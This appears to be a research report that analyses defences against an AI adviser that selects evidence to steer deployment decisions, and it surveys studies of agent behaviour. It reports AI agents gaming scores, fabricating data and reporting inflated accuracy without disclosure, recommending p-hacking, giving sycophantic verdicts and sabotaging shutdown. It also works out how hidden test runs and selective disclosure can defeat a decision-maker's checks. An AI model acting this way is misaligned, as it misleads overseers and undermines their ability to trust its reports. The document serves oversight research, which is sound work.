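Both sides have a point, but whether the reasons for a revision were good matters little to an adviser's choice of test. A rule works by making the adviser expect a refusal, and competition gives the decision-maker more to lose by refusing. Suppose declining a system now loses her 0.5 because a rival will take her customers. She then prefers to deploy at any posterior above 0.85 instead of 0.9, and an adviser that knows this will choose a test that leaves 15% of the deployed systems unsafe.

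Anthropic's promise was about safeguards rather than how strong a test result has to be, and we can't tell from one company's record how others would behave. Still, a developer with a public reputation for caution gave up a burdensome rule when competitors did not share the burden.

### What would make a rule binding

If the decision-maker can lower an announced threshold of 0.97 after seeing the result, she will deploy at any posterior probability above 0.9. An adviser that expects this designs its test as if she had announced no threshold.

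The rule can work even if the decision-maker might not keep to it, though. The adviser gets 30.9% of systems deployed with a test that meets her bar of 0.97, and 33.3% with its favourite test if she is sure to give in. It therefore prefers the stricter test if it thinks the chance that she will hold firm is more than about 7%. But if no feasible test meets the bar, the adviser goes back to its favourite test in case she gives in.

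A penalty for breaking the rule would make the rule more credible. A penalty of 0.70 is enough to stop her from deploying below the bar of 0.97, and because she never incurs it, she keeps the full gain of 0.22 per decision. With a smaller penalty, she would break the rule and incur the penalty at every deployment. The penalty would then cancel her gain, like the cost of approving that Tsakas and colleagues studied.

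A law could impose such a penalty, but the court or regulator would have to know when she had broken the rule. A company can always claim that its posterior was 0.97. A rule that names a test, a pass mark and a maximum rate of false passes is much easier to enforce.

No promise is needed if the decision is given to an outside approver who has more to lose. Suppose a regulator counts the public's losses and puts the harm from an unsafe deployment at 20 instead of 9. She would refuse any system with a posterior below 0.952 because refusing is best on her own figures. The adviser would have to meet that threshold, and the company would gain about 0.17 per decision on its own figures, compared with nothing if it decided for itself. But a regulator who depends on the company for evidence, funding or future employment may be less strict.

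Publication alone is a weaker constraint. It lets outsiders see when a company changes a rule, and their criticism is a kind of penalty. Anthropic published its revisions and was criticized, but it still dropped the pause commitment. A notice period would help more. If a looser rule took effect only after six months, a company couldn't use it to immediately approve the system it was evaluating.

### Which defences survive each weakness

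Suppose a decision-maker always keeps her rules but overestimates the chance that a system is safe by ten percentage points, about the size of the error in most of Farina and colleagues' treatments with selection. The table compares her with a decision-maker who judges evidence correctly but rewrites any rule she regrets. The adviser strongly favours deployment, cares a little about the outcome, and can run any test. Each entry is the decision-maker's value per decision, out of a possible 0.30.

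| Defence | Discounts poorly but keeps rules | Discounts correctly but breaks rules |
|---|---|---|
| None: she responds to each result | −0.38 | 0 |
| Announced bar of 0.97 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Cap of 15% on approvals | 0.15 | 0 |
| Option of a perfect check at a price of 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Required test that passes 1% of unsafe systems | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Poor discounting undermines the announced bar because the decision-maker misjudges whether the evidence has reached it. She deploys at a true posterior of 0.87 and loses 0.30 on average. The cap still works because it limits how many systems she deploys, whatever she believes about them. A quota has the same advantage if she can rank the systems correctly, as do statistical contracts if someone has measured how often unsafe systems pass. The option to check loses most of its value because she is too confident to use it when she should, although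 it still prevents most of the damage.

The announced and secret bars, the cap, the quota and the contracts all fail if the decision-maker can't keep to her rules, because each requires her to do something she will later regret. The check and rival advisers still work, because neither relies on her keeping a promise.

The required test works in both cases. The decision-maker can follow its result without estimating how the adviser selected the evidence, and she has no reason to regret doing so. Someone still has to measure the false-pass rate correctly, and a company in a hurry might skip the test. A ceiling on tests is the most demanding defence, because she has to interpret the adviser's deliberately vague results correctly and resist asking for the details she agreed not to see.

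## Whether AI systems select evidence, and whether the selection can be seen

A required test protects the decision-maker only if the result she sees comes from that test. Most other defences assume that she sees the design of every test and knows how many the adviser ran. An AI agent that runs fifty versions of a test and reports one would break both assumptions. Researchers have found AI systems selecting evidence in similar ways, though mostly for reasons that don't depend on the system favouring a particular answer.

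### Selection that nobody asked for

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a classification task, so that neither system could have seen it in training, and tested separately for several kinds of bad practice.

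In one test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to evaluate its method. The datasets differed in difficulty and had random names. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's stated picks came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left the scores out. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs, regardless of difficulty, so whoever ordered the list effectively chose the tests in those runs.

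Luo and colleagues also mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those five it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. Luo and colleagues could recognise the inflated scores because they knew how high an honest score could go, but a decision-maker often won't know that limit.

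The systems were also selective about which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, and reversed their scores on the test data. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and still choose the top-ranked experiment. The AI Scientist chose it 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. After the reversal, it chose the bottom-ranked experiment 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards.

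This bias arises because the component that scores experiments has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more favorable of two metrics. When the prompt listed one metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including ten in which the other would have looked better.

### Selection to please the user

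Meta's ABTest Agent helps staff interpret experiments that compare versions of a product. Ordinary code computes every number in its reports, so the model has little room to misreport a result. But the model chooses which analyses to run, so it can still influence which results people look at. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that "in a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. For example, it suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users had invited this by asking whether any seven-day period gave a significant result.

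Human analysts' time used to limit such searches, but the agent answers each new request in seconds. Making 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But Daley and colleagues note that rewording the request could get past these refusals. One of Meta's users, for instance, asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date.

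A hint about the expected answer can change an AI agent's verdict. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) describes two studies by Alizadeh and colleagues. In the first, coding agents checked whether published results could be reproduced, using 221 tasks from 54 papers (*SocSci-Repro-Bench*, 2026). A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex on reproducible results from 62% to 74%, but lowered its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. In the second study, a similar prompt raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis did not change, but the verdict did because the agent left out some of the rules for judging the results. A decision-maker who applied her own fixed rule to the same numbers would therefore have avoided the shift.

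The agent can also slant the analysis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. The first agent reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, a highly significant result. The second reported no association.

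Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the second agent's margin of error, from −0.05 to +0.06 points on the same scale, includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect. An adviser could do the same in a safety evaluation by running too few scenarios to reveal a real problem.

Safety testing gives an adviser plenty of room to select evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same model answers under different settings for the AI judge, and the measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An adviser could choose the setting that gave the score it preferred and report that score truthfully.

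### Whether the system has an aim of its own

None of these results requires an AI with its own goal. The research systems followed scoring rules that their developers wrote, and the other agents gave people the answers they seemed to want. Such systems can be just as dangerous, because an agent that tries to please a company hoping to deploy will act like an adviser biased towards deployment. But the remedy is different, because the company can change what the agent thinks the company wants.

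A decision-maker could check whether an AI adviser slants its choice of tests by asking it to design the same test several times, sometimes hinting that she hopes to deploy, sometimes that she hopes to decline, and sometimes giving no hint. If its choices follow her hints, it is probably trying to please her. If they favour deployment whatever she hints, the adviser has a bias that neutral wording won't remove.

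Even a constant bias would not prove that the agent has a goal. Gupta and colleagues list three other explanations for behaviour that looks goal-directed. The model may be following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, or applying a habit from training, such as finishing the task no matter what. Their example is models that sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

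*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and mislabelling while working as autonomous agents. Sabotage is harder to explain as an attempt to please the user. Choosing a favourable experiment and reporting it honestly is a different behaviour, and none of the studies described here shows a model doing this for a goal of its own.

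Models can select information strategically when someone gives them a goal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, told models to change another model's opinion on 475 claims and measured the change on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 shifted opinions by 1.27 points on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 0.42. Cheng and You then trained a small model by rewarding it for persuading, which raised its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against. A company that rewarded its adviser for approvals might accidentally teach it the same skill.

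The size of these effects is weak evidence of how far an AI could sway a person. The models wrote arguments instead of designing experiments, and the result depended heavily on the listener. Even before its training, the small model could shift the opinions of one listener, Mistral-7B, by 1.21 points with a single message. Cheng and You had 45 people review some of the conversations, but only to judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable.

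### What an adviser gains from hidden runs

If an adviser did have a goal, it might pursue it by hiding some of its tests. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies an adviser that runs its tests in private and shows the decision-maker only the results it chooses. She doesn't know how many tests it can run. The adviser cannot fake a result, and she sees the design of any test whose result it discloses.

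Arieli and Stewart prove that the adviser can still do as well as in the persuasion benchmark if two conditions hold. First, the adviser can always run at least one test. Second, the decision-maker has a reasonable response that the adviser never prefers to the outcomes it is aiming for, which lets her deter it from showing her anything unexpected. When the adviser always wants deployment, declining is such a response.

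In the deployment example, suppose the adviser can run at least one test and has a 10% chance of having to stop after each run, so it gets ten runs on average. Its best plan is to choose a test that passes every safe system and one in 201 unsafe ones, repeat it as often as possible, and disclose a single pass if it gets any. Repetition raises an unsafe system's chance of passing at least once to one in 21, the same as its chance of passing the adviser's preferred public test.

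Taken at face value, a pass on the one-in-201 test would mean the system is 98.9% likely to be safe. A decision-maker who allows for the hidden runs lowers this to 90%, deploys, and gains nothing on average. She is no worse off than under the benchmark, but only if she knows how many runs to expect. If she assumes ten and the adviser averages 20, she loses 0.27 per decision. If she still assumes ten and it averages 100, one in three unsafe systems passes and she loses 1.8. A faster model or cheaper computing can multiply the number of runs, so last year's estimate could be badly wrong.

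The adviser does worse if it sometimes can't run any tests. Suppose it can't test one system in ten. The decision-maker has to decline whenever she sees no evidence, because otherwise the adviser would stay silent after every failed test. She therefore declines some safe systems that the adviser couldn't test, and the deployment rate falls from 33.3% to 30%. She still gains nothing, since each system she deploys is only 90% likely to be safe.

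### When hidden runs hurt the adviser

The adviser's ability to run secret tests can also make its public evidence less convincing. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the adviser runs a first test in public and may then run others in secret. Whether this ability hurts the adviser depends on whether it would have an incentive to keep testing after getting the result it wanted.

Suppose a company can withhold a system, release it to a few customers, or release it to everyone. These options are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the adviser. The decision-maker chooses a limited release if her probability that the system is safe is at least one third, and a full release if it is at least two thirds. If her prior is 0.2, the adviser's best public test raises that probability to one third, just enough for a limited release, in 60% of cases.

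The adviser could then secretly run a perfect test and disclose the result only if the system is safe, turning a limited release into a full one. If it discloses nothing, the decision-maker suspects that the system failed this test, so her estimate drops below one third and she declines. When she is uncertain enough about how many secret tests are possible, the adviser can't reach the persuasion benchmark.

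This problem doesn't arise when the only options are to deploy or decline. Once a passed test has led the decision-maker to deploy, the adviser has nothing to gain from another test. The problem also disappears if she knows exactly how many extra tests the adviser can run, because the adviser can use its remaining runs on uninformative tests and disclose them all to prove that it is hiding nothing.

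When Arieli and Stewart require the decision-maker to accept unexpected proof that a system is safe, their condition is equivalent to the one in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* for an adviser that ranks decisions the same way in every state. Their main theorem seems to conflict with that paper because it assumes she can disbelieve such proof, and under that assumption the adviser could reach the benchmark even with three options.

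Uncertainty about hidden runs can even help the decision-maker. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* finds that if there is no upper limit on the number of runs the adviser might have made, there is an equilibrium in which she assumes the worst about anything the adviser hasn't proved. The adviser then reveals everything in its first test. In the deployment example, she would get the full 0.30, whereas she would get nothing if she knew the number of possible runs.

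Relying on this equilibrium would be risky, because there is another in which the adviser gets its benchmark outcome and the decision-maker gets nothing. The people in Farina and colleagues' experiments weren't nearly sceptical enough to play the first one. And if no perfect test is feasible, a decision-maker who demands proof will never deploy.

### What a complete log can show

With a complete log, the decision-maker knows how many tests the adviser ran, so she can't lose 1.8 per decision by underestimating the number. The log alone does not get her a better test, because the adviser can reach the persuasion benchmark even when she sees every run. It mainly supports the other defences. She can use it to check that the adviser ran a required test once and as written, and to count every run under a statistical contract.

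Luo and colleagues tested how much logs help a language model detect four problems in research projects, such as selective reporting. For each problem, the model audited 200 projects, half of which had the problem. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the problems but also flagging 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, the model would flag about 35 out of every 100, and only eight of those would have one.

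Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, and a newer model would probably do better. But they had planted some of the problems themselves, and they warn that their methods may miss misconduct that is subtler or leaves no trace in the logs. The adviser therefore shouldn't keep the log.

A record of experiments also leaves out choices made before the first run. The AI Scientist picked easy datasets while planning, so an auditor would find nothing suspicious in a log of its runs. To notice the bias, the auditor would need to see the planning stage and the full list of datasets the system could have chosen.

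Meta now audits completed sessions for signs of selection, such as searching across metrics or time periods for a significant result, or excluding data or extending an experiment after the results are in. Its software also rejects any report with a missing or empty required section. Daley and colleagues found that omissions could go unnoticed when the structure of reports varied from one run to the next.

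### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Scientists try to prevent selective reporting by preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before they collect the data. This works because they can't yet know which plan will give the result they want. An AI agent can often run the whole analysis within minutes, so it can try many versions in private, choose one, and then register it as the plan. Anyone who repeats the registered analysis may get the same result, which would make the study look reliable.

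*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking in research that uses a language model to label or generate data. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models and register it, along with precise rules for which future models are eligible. They then run the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't adjust their prompts to suit a model that doesn't exist yet, and prompts that produce a false result on one model often don't produce it on the next.

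Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, presumably none. The other was how often the second of two consecutive food diaries contained fewer calories, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day as the one with fewer calories at least 53% of the time.

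| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Recurred on the next model | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all usable results that were false effects | 12% | 24% |

They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, on which six of seven false effects disappeared. When they simulated researchers who strategically picked the most promising setup, the method still blocked at least 60% of false effects. It did not make real effects harder to detect. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

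The last two rows of the table give a better idea of what the method achieves. With only 100 pairs of diaries, coin flips would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so many of these false effects were probably due to chance. A setup that had produced a false effect on the diaries was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. With the reviews, such a setup was about twice as likely as the others to do so, so some of the advantage carried over, although the numbers are small.

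A decision-maker could apply the same idea to safety by having the adviser register a test before the system to be tested exists. Suppose she trusts a test that normally passes one in 42 unsafe systems, but the adviser has tuned it to pass one in seven. She would lose 0.6 per decision. If the tuning failed to carry over to the new system 73% of the time, her average loss would fall to about 0.05, which would still leave her slightly worse off than with no test.

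Preregistration doesn't help if the test is weak for every model. An adviser can register a test years ahead that leaves out a whole category of dangerous behaviour, and the test will still miss that behaviour when it is run on a new model. AI companies also have access to their own models before release, so an adviser inside one might already have tried its test on the "next" model. An outsider would need to choose a model that neither the adviser nor its developer could have used.

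### Having agents try to refute their own claims

Fa and Culjak propose that agents search for ways a claim could fail before anyone accepts it. The agent that produces an analysis would also suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn its conclusion. Researchers used to lack the time to run such checks routinely, but an agent can run them almost as easily as the original analysis. Fa and Culjak also want journals to require a runnable copy of each analysis, so that reviewers can have their own agents look for flaws in it.

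They cite a system called POPPER as evidence that this is feasible. It designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combines the results using e-values, the same scores that statistical contracts use. In one comparison, it did about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time.

But POPPER works only with existing data, and Fa and Culjak argue that reanalysing a dataset can't replace a new experiment designed to distinguish between explanations. In the vitamin D example, further analyses of the same survey might show which result was more robust, but not whether vitamin D affects depression.

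Self-criticism should help most when an agent has made an honest mistake or was trying too hard to please. It helps less with an adviser that has a goal, because that adviser would also choose the checks. If it always wants deployment, it can design its test and its attempts at refutation together so that one unsafe system in 21 survives them all, and the decision-maker again gains nothing. A rival adviser is a better choice to attempt the refutation, because it gains from finding a failure.

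## How much safety each defence buys and what it costs in research speed

Rival advisers, human-written tests and outside reviews all take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI agents for research. Whether a defence is worth the delay depends on how fast the agents work and how much people still have to do. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 measured what agents can do on problems with a clear score.

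### Research with a score to improve

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

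The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Other tactics were to train models with many random seeds and keep whichever happened to score best, or to change one answer at a time and infer the correct label from the change in score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified such entries.

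The results carried over only partly to new problems. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

In August, Chen and colleagues reported on agents that trained small models to avoid ten failures, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Anthropic says the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. For every failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models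 up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

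A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model to get a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

The August study also shows how a required test can be too weak. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests could miss losses as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. The methods they reported lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every one passed the tests.

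Such work may soon affect frontier models directly. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for GPUs. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

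The two agents did all the engineering without help, and the paper describes their initial ideas as reasonable. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

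Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but they still chose poor experiments. A bar or a quota changes what an adviser gains from a poor experiment, but it would not have made these agents better at designing experiments. A required test or an expert review could have caught the poor experiments.

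This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but stronger models have appeared since. The review is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because experts needed days to grade the work in depth.

### How human work limits the speed-up

Suppose a share h of a project has to run at human speed, and agents do the rest s times faster. The overall speed-up is then 1/(h + (1 − h)/s), a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

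| Speed of the agents | No human work | 5% human work | 20% human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 times human speed | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 5 |

Reserving work for people slows research proportionally more as agents get faster. When agents work at ten times human speed, reserving 20% of the work for people cuts the overall speed by almost two thirds. At a hundred times human speed, reserving the same share cuts it by 95%.

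Neither Anthropic study provides a value for s, because the people never reached the agents' scores and worked under different conditions. The share h is also hard to measure, because it includes only human work that delays the project. A test that people write while the agents are busy with something else may add nothing to h.

Reusing a test lowers h further. In the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and the agents then used the same benchmarks for every method they tried. If building the tests for one failure took 80 hours of human work, using them on 150 methods would bring that down to about half an hour per method.

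Wen and colleagues found in early trials that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps. Giving each agent a different, loosely defined starting direction helped. In the August study, starting from a human idea made no clear difference. A decision-maker may therefore lose little speed by fixing the final test and letting the agents choose how to search, but could lose a lot by approving every experiment.

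### What checks cost in practice

AI agents can now repeat some research cheaply. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had agents test how far the conclusions of ten management studies depended on choices made in the analysis. Each assessment took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), an agent matched all of its target results in twelve attempts at four papers. A typical attempt at one of the papers took about 2.2 hours.

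Repeating laboratory work is far slower. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a cancer-biology replication project that took an average of 197 weeks and $52,574 per paper. The original data were public for only four of the 193 experiments. Agents save much less time when a check needs new physical experiments or missing information.

Agents also often fail to reproduce published work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers and enough computing time for each. The best reproduction rate was 41% for papers released with everything needed, 27% when the agent had to train the model, and 15% when it had to write the code. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so more computing time would probably not have made most of them succeed.

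A replication check that often fails on safe systems is a poor condition for approval. Suppose it confirms 41% of safe systems and no unsafe ones. Requiring it would recover 41% of the value of perfect information, because the decision-maker would reject the other 59% of safe systems. A successful replication is good evidence of safety, but a failed one may only mean that the agent made a mistake.

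Somebody also has to judge the replications. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* says the organisers checked the winning entries by reading the logs themselves.

Human judgement can cost more than the work it assesses. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce one figure from a paper. They paid experts £150, plus bonuses, to rank three or six attempts, which comes to at least £25 to £50 per attempt. An AI judge is cheaper, and Salunkhe and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed fairly well with human graders. Its agreement with them on which papers an agent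 had reproduced was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Outside testing of frontier models has usually been short. miclchen collected test durations published by companies and evaluators in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In 2025 and 2026, they ranged from three working days for UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 to three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

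METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and computing credits. Company staff still have to help, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the "substantial effort" they put into the process.

An outside evaluator also has to make choices that can change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information,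 although METR says the company's review did not change METR's conclusions.

The effect on speed depends on how often a project has to wait for a check. Suppose a project takes people 100 working days and agents ten. A 20-day outside evaluation at the end raises the agents' total to 30 days and reduces the speed-up from 10 to 3.3. A three-day evaluation reduces it only to 7.7. If 20 such projects run one after another and feed into a single release, one 20-day evaluation at the end adds an average of one day per project, and the speed-up is 9.1.

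### The defences compared

The table applies each defence to the running example, where 30% of systems are safe, deploying a safe system gains 1, and deploying an unsafe one loses 9. The adviser favours deployment but cares a little about the outcome, and it can run a perfect test. The decision-maker judges evidence correctly and sticks to her rules.

| Defence | Value recovered | What she must know | How it fails | Cost in time |
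|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | How often unsafe systems pass | The adviser designs its test around her bar | None |
| Retraining the adviser | 100% if its bonus falls below 9, otherwise 0% | Whether the training worked | Good behaviour does not extend to choosing tests | Training and audits for each new adviser |
| Announced bar of 0.97 | 72% | How good the best feasible test is | No test reaches the bar, or she gives in | Little, but she may approve nothing |
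| Secret bar between 0.9 and 1 | 100% | That the adviser favours deployment | She changes the bar after seeing the result | Little, but she turns away good systems if no perfect test exists |
| Cap of 15% on approvals | 50% | Which systems look safest | She lifts the cap for a promising system | Little, but she turns away half of the safe systems |
| Quota of 4.3% | 14% | What share of systems is safe | All systems share a flaw, or no test is informative | Little, but she turns away most safe systems |
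| Statistical contract | Up to 100% | How often unsafe systems pass, and what approval is worth to the adviser | The fee does not deter the AI | Setting and collecting the fee |
| Required test that passes 1% of unsafe systems | 79% | How often unsafe systems pass | Systems learn to pass it without becoming safer | Human design, spread over many uses |
| Perfect test in a random 10% of cases | 10% | That the replacement test is good | The adviser's other tests stay the same | Human design for some decisions |
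| Option of a perfect check at a price of 0.1 | 90% | When the evidence is too weak | The check makes errors that the adviser can exploit | Little if she rarely uses it, but it has to be ready |
| Rival adviser | Up to 100% | That it wants to find failures | Both advisers have the same blind spots | Computing time, and people to settle disputes |
| List with only a one-in-42 test | 50% | How often unsafe systems pass | The test misses new kinds of failure | Human design and updates |
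| Ceiling on tests | 0% | What the adviser wants | The adviser adds noise to the permitted test | Little |

The statistical contract reaches 100% only if the adviser knows which systems are unsafe and the fee stops it from submitting them. The table leaves out a complete log and preregistration because they mainly support the other defences.

Human-written tests, lists and expert checks raise h unless people can reuse them or prepare them in advance. Rival advisers, replications and extra scenarios mainly require more computing, unless a person has to settle a disagreement. Bars, caps and quotas take almost no time to apply, but they lead the decision-maker to turn away some good systems, which can also slow research if those systems would have helped with it.

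### What the example leaves out

The percentages depend heavily on the stakes. Suppose an unsafe deployment loses 99 instead of 9, so the approval bar is 0.99. A pass on the required test in the table raises the decision-maker's posterior only to 0.977, which is below the bar, so the test becomes worthless. To recover 79%, the test could pass only about one unsafe system in 1,100. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 unsafe systems with no false passes, compared with 299 for the original test.

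The example also leaves out the value lost by waiting. If a delay reduced the value of a safe system by 5%, the required test would be worth 0.22 per decision instead of 0.24. At the original stakes, the test would remain worthwhile until the delay destroyed 79% of a safe system's value. A company that could lose its market to a rival might lose that much, but an ordinary delay of a few weeks would rarely cause such a loss.

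Real systems are also not simply safe or unsafe, and successive models from one company may share the same flaw. The adviser in the example can tune its test perfectly to the decision-maker's bar. A less capable adviser would steer her less effectively, but it might make honest mistakes, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did. The example ignores such mistakes.

### Matching the defence to the stakes

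When a wrong choice does little harm and people can reverse it, even a perfect test may not justify the delay. Suppose a wrong choice loses only 0.2, because the team soon notices and undoes it. The decision-maker is willing to approve without evidence, which gains her 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16 per choice. A perfect test run by people would raise this to 0.30, but suppose it also raised the human share of the work from 5% to 20%. If agents work ten times as fast as people, she would get through 3.6 choices with the test in the time she could get through 6.9 without it, so her total gain would be about 1.1 either way.

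When an unsafe approval loses 9, decisions made without a defence are worth nothing on average, so making them faster doesn't help. With the required test, the same 3.6 decisions are worth about 0.85.

Routine research therefore suits defences that people set up once and software applies. People can write the scoring tests and hide some of them from the agents, which search freely while a system outside their control logs every run. Other agents can then replicate a random sample of the results. At the median price in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 20 replications would cost about $1,100, or 6% of the budget of the April study. That study also suggests having agents invent the methods and people check them, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

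A choice is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake. If an agent picks slanted scenarios for a later safety test, that slant becomes part of the evidence for deployment. The decision-maker should protect such choices as carefully as the deployment decision, even if they look minor and each takes an agent only a few minutes.

For deployment, a required test and an independent check work better together than either does alone. Suppose every system first has to pass the required test in the table. The adviser may then add evidence, and the decision-maker can run an independent check that costs 0.1 and misses 5% of unsafe systems at random. Without the required test, that check was worth nothing, because the adviser sent it about 103 unsafe systems in every 210 candidates and benefited from its misses. The required test leaves the adviser only one or two unsafe systems in 210 to send.

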